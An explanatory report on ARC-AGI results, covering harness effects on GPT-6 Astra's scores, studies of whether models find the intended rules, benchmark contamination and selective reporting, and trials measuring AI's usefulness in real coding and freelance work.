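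### Why Astra has two scores

In September, ARC Prize tested Astra with both of its harnesses. They differ in essentially the same two settings as in OpenAI's July experiment. The Provider Adapter preserves private reasoning and compacts long conversations. With the Standard harness, Astra has only its own notes, so it has to predict what it will need later.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness:

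| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The 99.9% score is the best of six runs, but choosing the best run makes little difference because the average with the adapter is 98.3%. With the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on how much Astra reasons before each move. This may be because Astra has to work out much of the game again each time, which takes a lot of reasoning to do well, whereas with the adapter it can build on what it has already understood.

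The top row is harder to explain. With reasoning switched off, there should be little or no private reasoning for the adapter to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Some of the benefit must come from elsewhere, perhaps from a better record of the game so far. A model with reasoning switched off can also still think in its visible replies, and with the Standard harness that thinking would survive to the next move, unlike private reasoning. This could explain why Astra did better on that harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This is a guess, and ARC Prize offers no explanation.

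In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write) and took less than a third of the time. The 99.9% run still cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* charts only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which would exclude all twelve Astra runs.

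With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. It now reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Astra's score doesn't show how it reached that understanding.

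### Harnesses built for the test

The Provider Adapter is a general feature of OpenAI's service. Other harnesses have been much more specific to the benchmark. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 and 0% on bp35.

ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. The Duke harness let the model write Python code to search its history of moves, so it didn't have to keep the whole history in its context window. On the three original games, the model with this harness needed about as many moves as people do.

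The Decoder described the 97.1% as a score on a known game and the 0% as a score on an unfamiliar one. The technical paper is less clear, because it names the three games as ls20, ft09 and vc33, not tr87. If the Duke team had never worked on tr87, its harness carried over to at least one new game, and the contrast would be weaker evidence against harnesses than ARC Prize suggested. The contrast would still show that success on one game does not guarantee success on another.

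A harness can also contain the solutions outright. To show this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

### Which score is the model's own?

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that Astra's 99.9% is the score of a model combined with a harness, while OpenAI sells just the model. Many outlets, including TNW, had compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the official harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both from the official harness. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, where the model must decide for itself what to remember.

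OpenAI argues that its models learned to work with retained reasoning and compaction, which its own products use, so the Standard harness tests them without part of their system. Chollet largely accepted this argument in his reply to the July post, which The Decoder reported. He would exclude harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he considers general settings fair if all customers can use them and the developer did not create them for ARC-AGI-3. He called the resulting differences between companies' settings "a potential parity issue" but found them acceptable as long as the settings and costs are reported.

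OpenAI has the better argument when Astra is compared with people. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and nobody would test how well a person learns a game by erasing those thoughts after every move. The adapter gives Astra a similar memory without adding any information about the games, and any developer can use the same features.

The Standard score is more useful for comparing different companies' models, because every model gets the same interface. It still doesn't measure the model alone, since a model that happens to write good notes will do better than one that keeps its best ideas in its private reasoning, even if both understand the game equally well.

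Much of the progress between July and September was real on either view. With the official set-up, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With retained reasoning and compaction, it rose from 38.3% on the public games to 99.9% on the semi-private ones. The choice of harness mainly affects the date at which AI appeared to catch up. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia let Claude Opus 5 clear every level, which suggests that a model from July could already do far more than its official 30.2% indicated. TNW doesn't say how many moves the model needed or how closely Nvidia had fitted the harness to the games.

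### The ARC Prize 2026 results

On 4 December 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation announced that four teams had scored above 85% in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, where the previous year's winner had scored 24.03%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing for the Austrian Fields Model Initiative, won with 91.25%. The initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, says that 3,543 teams competed and that Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

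This result avoids the risk of leaking the puzzles that comes with testing commercial models, because ARC Prize can run contest entries offline. It is weaker evidence of general ability, since contest teams build their systems specifically for these puzzles, but it does show that a high score no longer requires a giant commercial model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

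Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, up from the 12.58% with which it won the preview contest a year earlier. Chen came second, 1.4 points behind. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. In December, Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place among the research papers for a method that keeps a complete record of the game and lets the model search it with code. The method is closely related to the Duke harness that ARC Prize had used as a warning in the spring, and Fox was the lead author of that work too.

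Commercial models still score higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% with the adapter, but it scored 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Standard score, 81.2%. ARC Prize's results page also lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, presumably with an adapter, since the page lists adapter scores for the other two models.

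## Do systems that pass ARC-AGI reason in the way the test intends?

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 score only whether the output grid is right. A system can get it right by finding the rule the puzzle's designer intended or another pattern that happens to give the same answer. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, the score someone gets, from competence, the ability the score is supposed to reflect. The distinction matters for forecasts because an unintended pattern may stop working when the puzzles change.

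### Asking models for their rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule behind each puzzle as well as produce the output grid. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style test items designed to be easy for people. Each item depends on one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. Three reasoning models from 2025 had one attempt at each item. The researchers compared their answers and rules with those that online workers had given in an earlier study.

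The team then sorted the rules into three groups: those that matched the intended concept, those that fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the demonstrations. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, which Claude Sonnet 4 stated correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. Its rule fits the demonstrations, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, so recolouring the puzzle could break it. Gemini's grid for the test was also wrong. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude looked at the rarest colours and chose the one with the second-smallest number, but still got the right answer.

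The models in the table used medium reasoning effort and could run Python code. "Text" means the model received each grid as rows of digits, and "image" means it saw a picture, as the people did. The last column gives results on text for the models and on images for people.

| Solver | Right grid, text | Right grid, image | Intended rule, image | Right answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
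| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | about 19% |
| People | – | 73% | – | about 7% |

With text, o3 scored slightly higher than people, but its score would drop to about 55% if answers that came with an unintended or wrong rule didn't count. With images, the scores understated how often all three models found the intended rule, because they stated it more often than they produced the right grid. This was partly because they had trouble reading the images, often getting even the size of the grid wrong.

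A model might state one rule and use another. Beger and colleagues checked for this and found that the grid followed the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. The comparison with people is less certain. The researchers had no rules for people's wrong answers and couldn't classify about 19% of the rules for people's right answers. If all of the unclassified rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the real gap may be smaller than the one in the table. People also never had to work from rows of digits, which might have led them to numerical patterns too.

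About a quarter of o3's successes did not show the ability the puzzles were meant to test. Most of the others did, so shortcuts can't be the main reason for its score.

### Other uses of the same rule

Someone who has understood a rule can do more with it than fill in one grid. *PotARCin*, by three members of the same team, tested five other uses of each rule on newer models:

- writing a program that carries out the rule
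- judging whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- making up a new example
- repairing a faulty example without changing too much of it
- working backwards from an output grid to a possible input

On the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84% to 89% of the ordinary grids right. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, got 63% and 73%. But the five models passed all five other tests on 21% to 58% of the puzzles, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

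These figures sound worse than they are. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. The figures also have no human score for comparison. The researchers made sure that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle, but they didn't give people the five other tests, and most people couldn't write the program.

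A further experiment with GPT-5.4 helps to separate unreliability from a lack of understanding. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which it had passed all five tests and ran each test ten more times. At least one failure occurred in 25.5% of trials when the model tried five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when it tried a single test five times. So most of these failures would have appeared even if the same test had been repeated. On these puzzles, GPT-5.4 seems to have been able to find the rule but not to apply it correctly every time.

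*PotARCin* also reports that models often contradict rules they have correctly written down. When a model's program was right but its answer on another test was wrong, the answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time on the public puzzles. A low figure is expected, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program, but the result does show that the models weren't just applying a slightly wrong rule consistently. Each test began in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again without seeing its program. People who had to start afresh each time might contradict themselves too.

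### One rule, ten grids

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models apply a rule consistently. The researchers wrote software that creates ConceptARC-style puzzles by combining a scene, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. With it they made 1,600 new puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so we can't infer from the results how the strongest commercial models would do.

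The best of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17%.

If the model knew each rule either perfectly or not at all, it would solve all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles and none in the rest. If it had the same independent chance of failing on every grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. The real figure lies between these, so on many puzzles the model used a method that worked for some grids and failed for others. This could be a partial rule, a shortcut, or the right rule applied inconsistently. An ordinary ARC puzzle has too few test grids to distinguish any of these from a firm grasp of the rule.

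Mondorf and colleagues also recorded a model's internal activity just after it had read the demonstrations, and checked which puzzles produced similar activity. In Qwen3.5-27B, the activity for a given puzzle was closer to that for a puzzle requiring the same action, such as recolouring or moving objects, than to that for one requiring a different action 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among puzzles that looked alike, the figure fell only to 71.6%.

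This is evidence that the model represents the puzzles at a more abstract level than the colours of individual cells. But the grouping followed actions more closely than ConceptARC's own concepts, for which the figure was 64.5%. The researchers also haven't shown that the model uses these representations to produce its answers.

### Tiny networks and a solver without one

Some systems that can do almost nothing else also do well on ARC. The systems below have far fewer parameters (the numbers in a network that training adjusts) than the large language models behind commercial products, which have billions or more.

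| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | about 76% | about 17% |
| Eight Cognizant models together | 8 × 75 million | about 80% | about 22% |
| 2026 contest entry | 76 million | – | 35.69% |
| AlexNot | none | – | 13.33% |

CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model both won paper awards in the 2025 contest. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, CompressARC starts with a random network for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone, looking for the shortest description of the grids. The Tiny Recursive Model drafts an answer, then improves it up to 16 times with the same small network. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a simplified version that reached 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The contest entry in the table is the one Faisal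 reported in December.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch only on ARC-related data. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The model's vocabulary consists of ten colours and four layout markers, so it can't read a sentence. Its score is about the same as the o3 preview's 75.7%, which attracted wide attention in December 2024, though o3 was tested on semi-private puzzles and Cognizant's model on public ones.

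Much of the skill came from the developers. They gave the model the row and column of each cell, and trained it on recoloured, rotated and resized copies of the puzzles, which taught it that such changes don't affect the rule. They also included the demonstrations from the evaluation puzzles in the training data, but not the answers. Tiny networks often need to train on a new puzzle's demonstrations before they can attempt it. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), a network that scored 10% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored 6.67% on unseen ones after further training on the unseen puzzles' demonstrations.

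Mondorf and colleagues trained an 18-million-parameter network on their new puzzles. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved 17.59% of the test grids. With 24, it solved 77.4% of the grids and completed 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the much larger language models. The comparison wasn't fair, because those models had seen only three demonstrations, but the network's improvement shows how much a narrow system can gain from extra examples. This is why Chollet's formula divides by experience.

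AlexNot doesn't use a neural network. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* as a search for the program that best compresses the demonstrations, guided by pattern detectors based on core knowledge. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and costs $0.000035. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24.03%, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Another version rediscovers equations from noisy scientific and business data, so the method has uses beyond coloured grids.

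Cognizant's model can only solve grid puzzles, yet it scores 76% on ARC-AGI-1, so such a score isn't good evidence of general ability by itself. Chollet had hoped that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn many other jobs from a few demonstrations, and Cognizant's model can't. But its result doesn't show how large language models solve the puzzles. A general-purpose model may have learned a similar set of tricks from ARC-like training data, or it may be using abilities that also help it on other tasks.

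Case and Danger argue that ARC was only meant to detect a bare minimum of fluid intelligence. On that reading, the small solvers count less against the benchmark. CompressARC does learn each puzzle from very little experience, which is what Chollet wanted to reward, but only over a tiny range of tasks.

ARC-AGI-2 was harder for all these small systems, but the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on it with a system built specifically for these puzzles.

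### Overfitting to the ARC format

A model overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on anything different. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that frontier models have overfitted to ARC's format, even though the test puzzles are secret. Its evidence is the colour code in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. The code showed that the model recognised the format, but it didn't show how much this helped.

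Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 more directly. They replaced each digit in the public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Accuracy fell substantially in both runs on each set.

They suggest that the model had overfitted to the digits. This is probably part of the explanation, but symbols such as "&" and "%" also have special meanings in computer code, and grids of them may be harder for models to process for reasons unrelated to ARC. Repeating the swap on grid puzzles very unlike ARC's would help separate the two explanations.

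Mondorf and colleagues found another suggestive gap, with their language models averaging 54.39% on the original ConceptARC puzzles, which have been public since 2023, but only 31.18% on the new ones. Some of the difference may come from exposure to the old puzzles. The new ones may also be harder, for example because many show a count as stripes drawn over the grid instead of as a separate bar.

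### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed at the games

ARC-AGI-3 gives researchers more evidence, because they can replay every move beside the model's reasoning. In May 2026, ARC Prize analysed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had both scored below 1%. Its staff wrote a strategy for each public game, used AI coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

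Most often, the models identified what a key did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth move, Opus had found how to turn the bucket and how to apply the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan.

Knowledge from training also misled the models, which confused the games with ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about key combinations, for the arcade game Breakout. The Decoder quotes reasoning in which the model guesses that the central object might be the ball.

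Sometimes a model won a level without working out its rules. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while acting on the false rule that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking the targets and never recovered. Its false rule resembles the unintended rules in ConceptARC, but a game has later levels where a wrong rule can fail.

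ARC Prize concluded that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any. In ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect but then went back to considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The official harness may have contributed to this if it discarded GPT-5.5's private reasoning between moves, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol's. The scored runs didn't show GPT-5.5's reasoning, so ARC Prize took it from separate runs in which the model was prompted to explain itself.

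### How Astra played

By September, GPT-6 Astra was doing much better at turning what it saw into rules. ARC Prize found that it kept notes in its own shorthand, recording the objects, their positions, the rules and any unfinished plans. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. Another lists the length each of two moving parts should reach at every step in a sequence of changes.

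ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program for navigating the maze. It then added programs for combat and for the patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what happened. A check like this could have exposed Opus's mistaken theory about clicking. The human testers had no such tools, so these runs measure the model and its tools together.

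The notes are examples that ARC Prize selected. Beger and colleagues sorted o3's rules into intended and unintended ones, but nobody has done this for all of Astra's rules. With the Provider Adapter, much of the reasoning is also hidden from outsiders.

The move counts are more systematic evidence. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than people on 96% of levels. It would have needed more if it had been winning mainly by trial and error.

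The result is stronger evidence that Astra understood the games than that it needs less experience than a careful person would. It doesn't establish that Astra learns faster than people in general. Astra can consider many possible moves before making one, and the thinking doesn't count against it. The testers' bonus was for finishing games, so they had little financial reason to think hard to save a move.

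### Which shortcuts could still explain the scores?

Astra's results make three explanations for its success much less likely. Memorised solutions would be little help in games it hadn't seen, unless the semi-private games had leaked. Blind search would use too many moves. A lucky misunderstanding of the rules could win a few easy levels, but would be unlikely to produce efficient play on nearly all of them, because later levels combine and extend the earlier rules.

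Earlier models' grid scores still overstated how well they handled new rules. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all did well on ordinary ARC-AGI-1 grids, but they had trouble with the other uses of the same rules in *PotARCin*, and The Decoder reported that all three scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. *PotARCin* did not test Astra, so it does not show whether Astra has the same weakness.

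Practice on similar games remains a possible explanation. Developers can train on the 25 public games, and people and AI systems have played ARC-AGI-3 more than a million times. A developer could also generate thousands of new games in the same style. Training on them could teach a model habits that would save moves in a hidden game, such as trying each key, looking for a goal and allowing for added complications in later levels. The practice wouldn't count towards the score.

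There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this, and it wouldn't obviously be cheating, since many of the human testers had presumably played video games before. But it would change what we can conclude from the result, because the model might have learned the conventions of ARC-AGI-3 rather than how to explore unfamiliar systems in general. Testing the same model on equally difficult games in an unfamiliar format would help to distinguish these possibilities, because a general skill should carry over and knowledge of the conventions might not.

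The games also suit Astra's way of working unusually well. ARC Prize points out that they are deterministic, meaning that the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and that their goals are fixed. Unlike much of the work people do, each game therefore has an exact set of rules to discover, and once Astra has written them down, it can plan with confidence.

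## Why can a high benchmark score be a poor guide to real work?

Many AI benchmarks have fixed goals and exact rules, like ARC-AGI-3's games, because tasks with a known answer are easy to grade. In a lot of paid work, by contrast, the client may be vague about what they want, and someone has to judge whether the result is good enough. Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to usefulness. The questions may have been in the model's training data, or its developer may have trained it for that kind of test or published only the best results.

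### What 445 benchmark papers tested

Bean and colleagues found evidence of construct validity in only about half of the benchmark papers they reviewed. They also recorded what kinds of task the papers used. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model narrowed them to 522. Experts checked those by hand and kept 445, and reviewers answered 21 questions about each.

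Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a request in plain English into a working database query. About 41% used at least some artificial tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. In 81% of the benchmarks, at least part of the score depended on an exact match with the expected answer. Only 31% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

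Many researchers also chose their questions because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good AIME score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

The review recommends that benchmark makers define the ability they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. It also recommends that they prepare for contamination, report statistical uncertainty, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim that the test measures the intended ability.

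The percentages are approximate. When two people reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which are often the ones in the news.

### Old questions and new ones

Contamination has probably raised scores on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark. Bean and colleagues note that models do significantly worse on newly written problems similar to the originals.

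OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra provide a more recent example. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because the models' training data might have included these vulnerabilities, OpenAI built another version from vulnerabilities from the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

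The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Either way, the old test was misleading, because it made Sol look almost four-fifths as good as Astra, when Sol succeeded about one-seventh as often as Astra on recent vulnerabilities.

### Training towards the test

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a developer can raise its model's score by ten points either by spending a year making the model generally better or by spending a month generating practice problems in the test's format. If customers and investors are watching the score, the developer has a strong reason to generate the practice problems. The score then reflects preparation more and ability less than it did before anyone cared about it.

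A high benchmark score can be a poor guide to real work without anyone acting in bad faith. Bean and colleagues point out that when many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, they keep the techniques that work on it and drop the others. After a few years, the remaining techniques suit that benchmark especially well, even if no model has seen its questions.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, seems to have suffered from both problems. It consists of 500 issues from real open-source software projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model receives the unfixed code and a description of the issue, then writes a patch. Automated tests check that the patch solves the problem and breaks nothing else. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, which it considered relatively low. But *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that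 in February 2026, OpenAI argued that contamination and badly designed tests had made the benchmark unsuitable for measuring the best models. A small share of flawed tasks matters more as scores approach 100%, because flawed tasks then make up much of what remains unsolved.

### The numbers that changed after Astra's launch

Developers also decide which results to publish and under which settings. OpenAI published its launch post for Astra, withdrew it and republished it the same afternoon with different numbers. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the post. The table shows some of the changes, and its last column gives figures from a later version of the post.

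| Result | First version | Republished version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had revised the numbers to give its best estimate of how the available models perform, and that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers couldn't buy. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the updates, because these settings often change in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to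 say what has changed whenever they revise a score.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that Astra's system card, the technical document published with the model, didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

The original figures were restored, and some of the other edits raised the scores of Anthropic's models, so the changes look more like confusion than a lasting attempt to favor Astra. But ordinary noise of a few points doesn't explain the drop of almost ten points in Claude Fable 5.1's score. Anyone who read the post that evening would have thought Astra's lead in mathematics was about twice as large as the first version showed.

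Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% in the published post. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort, both with the Provider Adapter, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better run. Its post says that scores are "the maximum at any effort".

When models have similar scores, reporting only the best run can decide which one ranks first. If a model's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of six runs will on average be about 2.5 points above the model's true mean. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, OpenAI listed Astra first with 74.1%, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash with 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 with 73.7%, but these differences are too small to show which model is better.

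A company can also leave a test out of its launch materials. GDPval is OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, a subject close to the company's definition of AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials had no GDPval score for Astra. There may be an innocent reason. But when the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, Astra's rating on an economically weighted set of tasks fell by around 80 Elo points, as TNW reported. In Elo, a rating system from chess, an 80-point gap means the higher-rated side should win about 61% of the time. The same firm found a gain of about the same size on long knowledge-work tasks, so the overall results were mixed.

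### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even an honest score on fresh questions can mislead if the grader checks less than a customer would. The people who maintain a software project care whether new code is readable and follows the project's conventions, as well as whether it passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much difference this makes. ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code.)

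METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with an approval rate of 34% would therefore score 50%.

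Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests. Across five models from 2024 and 2025, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated ones. Some rejected patches were just badly written. Others broke different parts of the program, or didn't fix the original problem despite passing the tests.

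METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated scores. If this difference were reliable, it would matter for forecasts, because benchmarks would overstate the speed of progress as well as its level. But the difference shrank to 4 points, with a very large margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best of their time.

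The models had one attempt at each patch, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. OpenAI tried something similar when it ran Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode, telling the model to follow each project's conventions and produce "clean, mergeable code." The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate may be quite different for the models of late 2026.

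### Does AI make programmers faster?

A patch that passes every test may not save time if someone has to check it carefully, and one that needs more work still can. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured time directly in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

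Tasks took experts 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. According to METR, the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified issues without help. Few people who saw that score would have expected the same generation of tools to slow experts down.

This result covered early-2025 tools and people who knew their code unusually well, and it is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero, so AI may have made no difference.

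METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because the developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

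The trial therefore lacked many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the real speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids the problem by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

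That is a large gain between two models released in the same year. However, the study had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model helps. The task was also unusually similar to a benchmark, because a clock could measure success.

### Projects that clients paid for

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closer to ordinary paid work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, including animation, architectural drawings, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. For each project, human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

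When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The most common faults were amateurish quality and missing or unfinished parts. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-6 Astra has no published result on this benchmark.

Some of the increase comes from a better set-up. In the first tests, an agent could spend at most $30 per project. The limit for Fable 5 was $150, and a second agent criticised its work so that it could revise it. This is a reasonable way to find out what the model can do, but $150 is not much less than the median price of hiring a person.

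The index also understates AI's usefulness in some ways. A project counts as a failure even if the AI did most of it well and a professional could have finished the rest in an hour. But the index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, which may be harder for AI to take over.

The Center for AI Safety found no sign that the models failed mainly because the projects were long. Success rates were flat or even rose slightly as the human working time increased. The models still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they could finish in minutes some artwork or code that would take a person hours. Using longer tasks therefore won't by itself make a benchmark representative of work in general.

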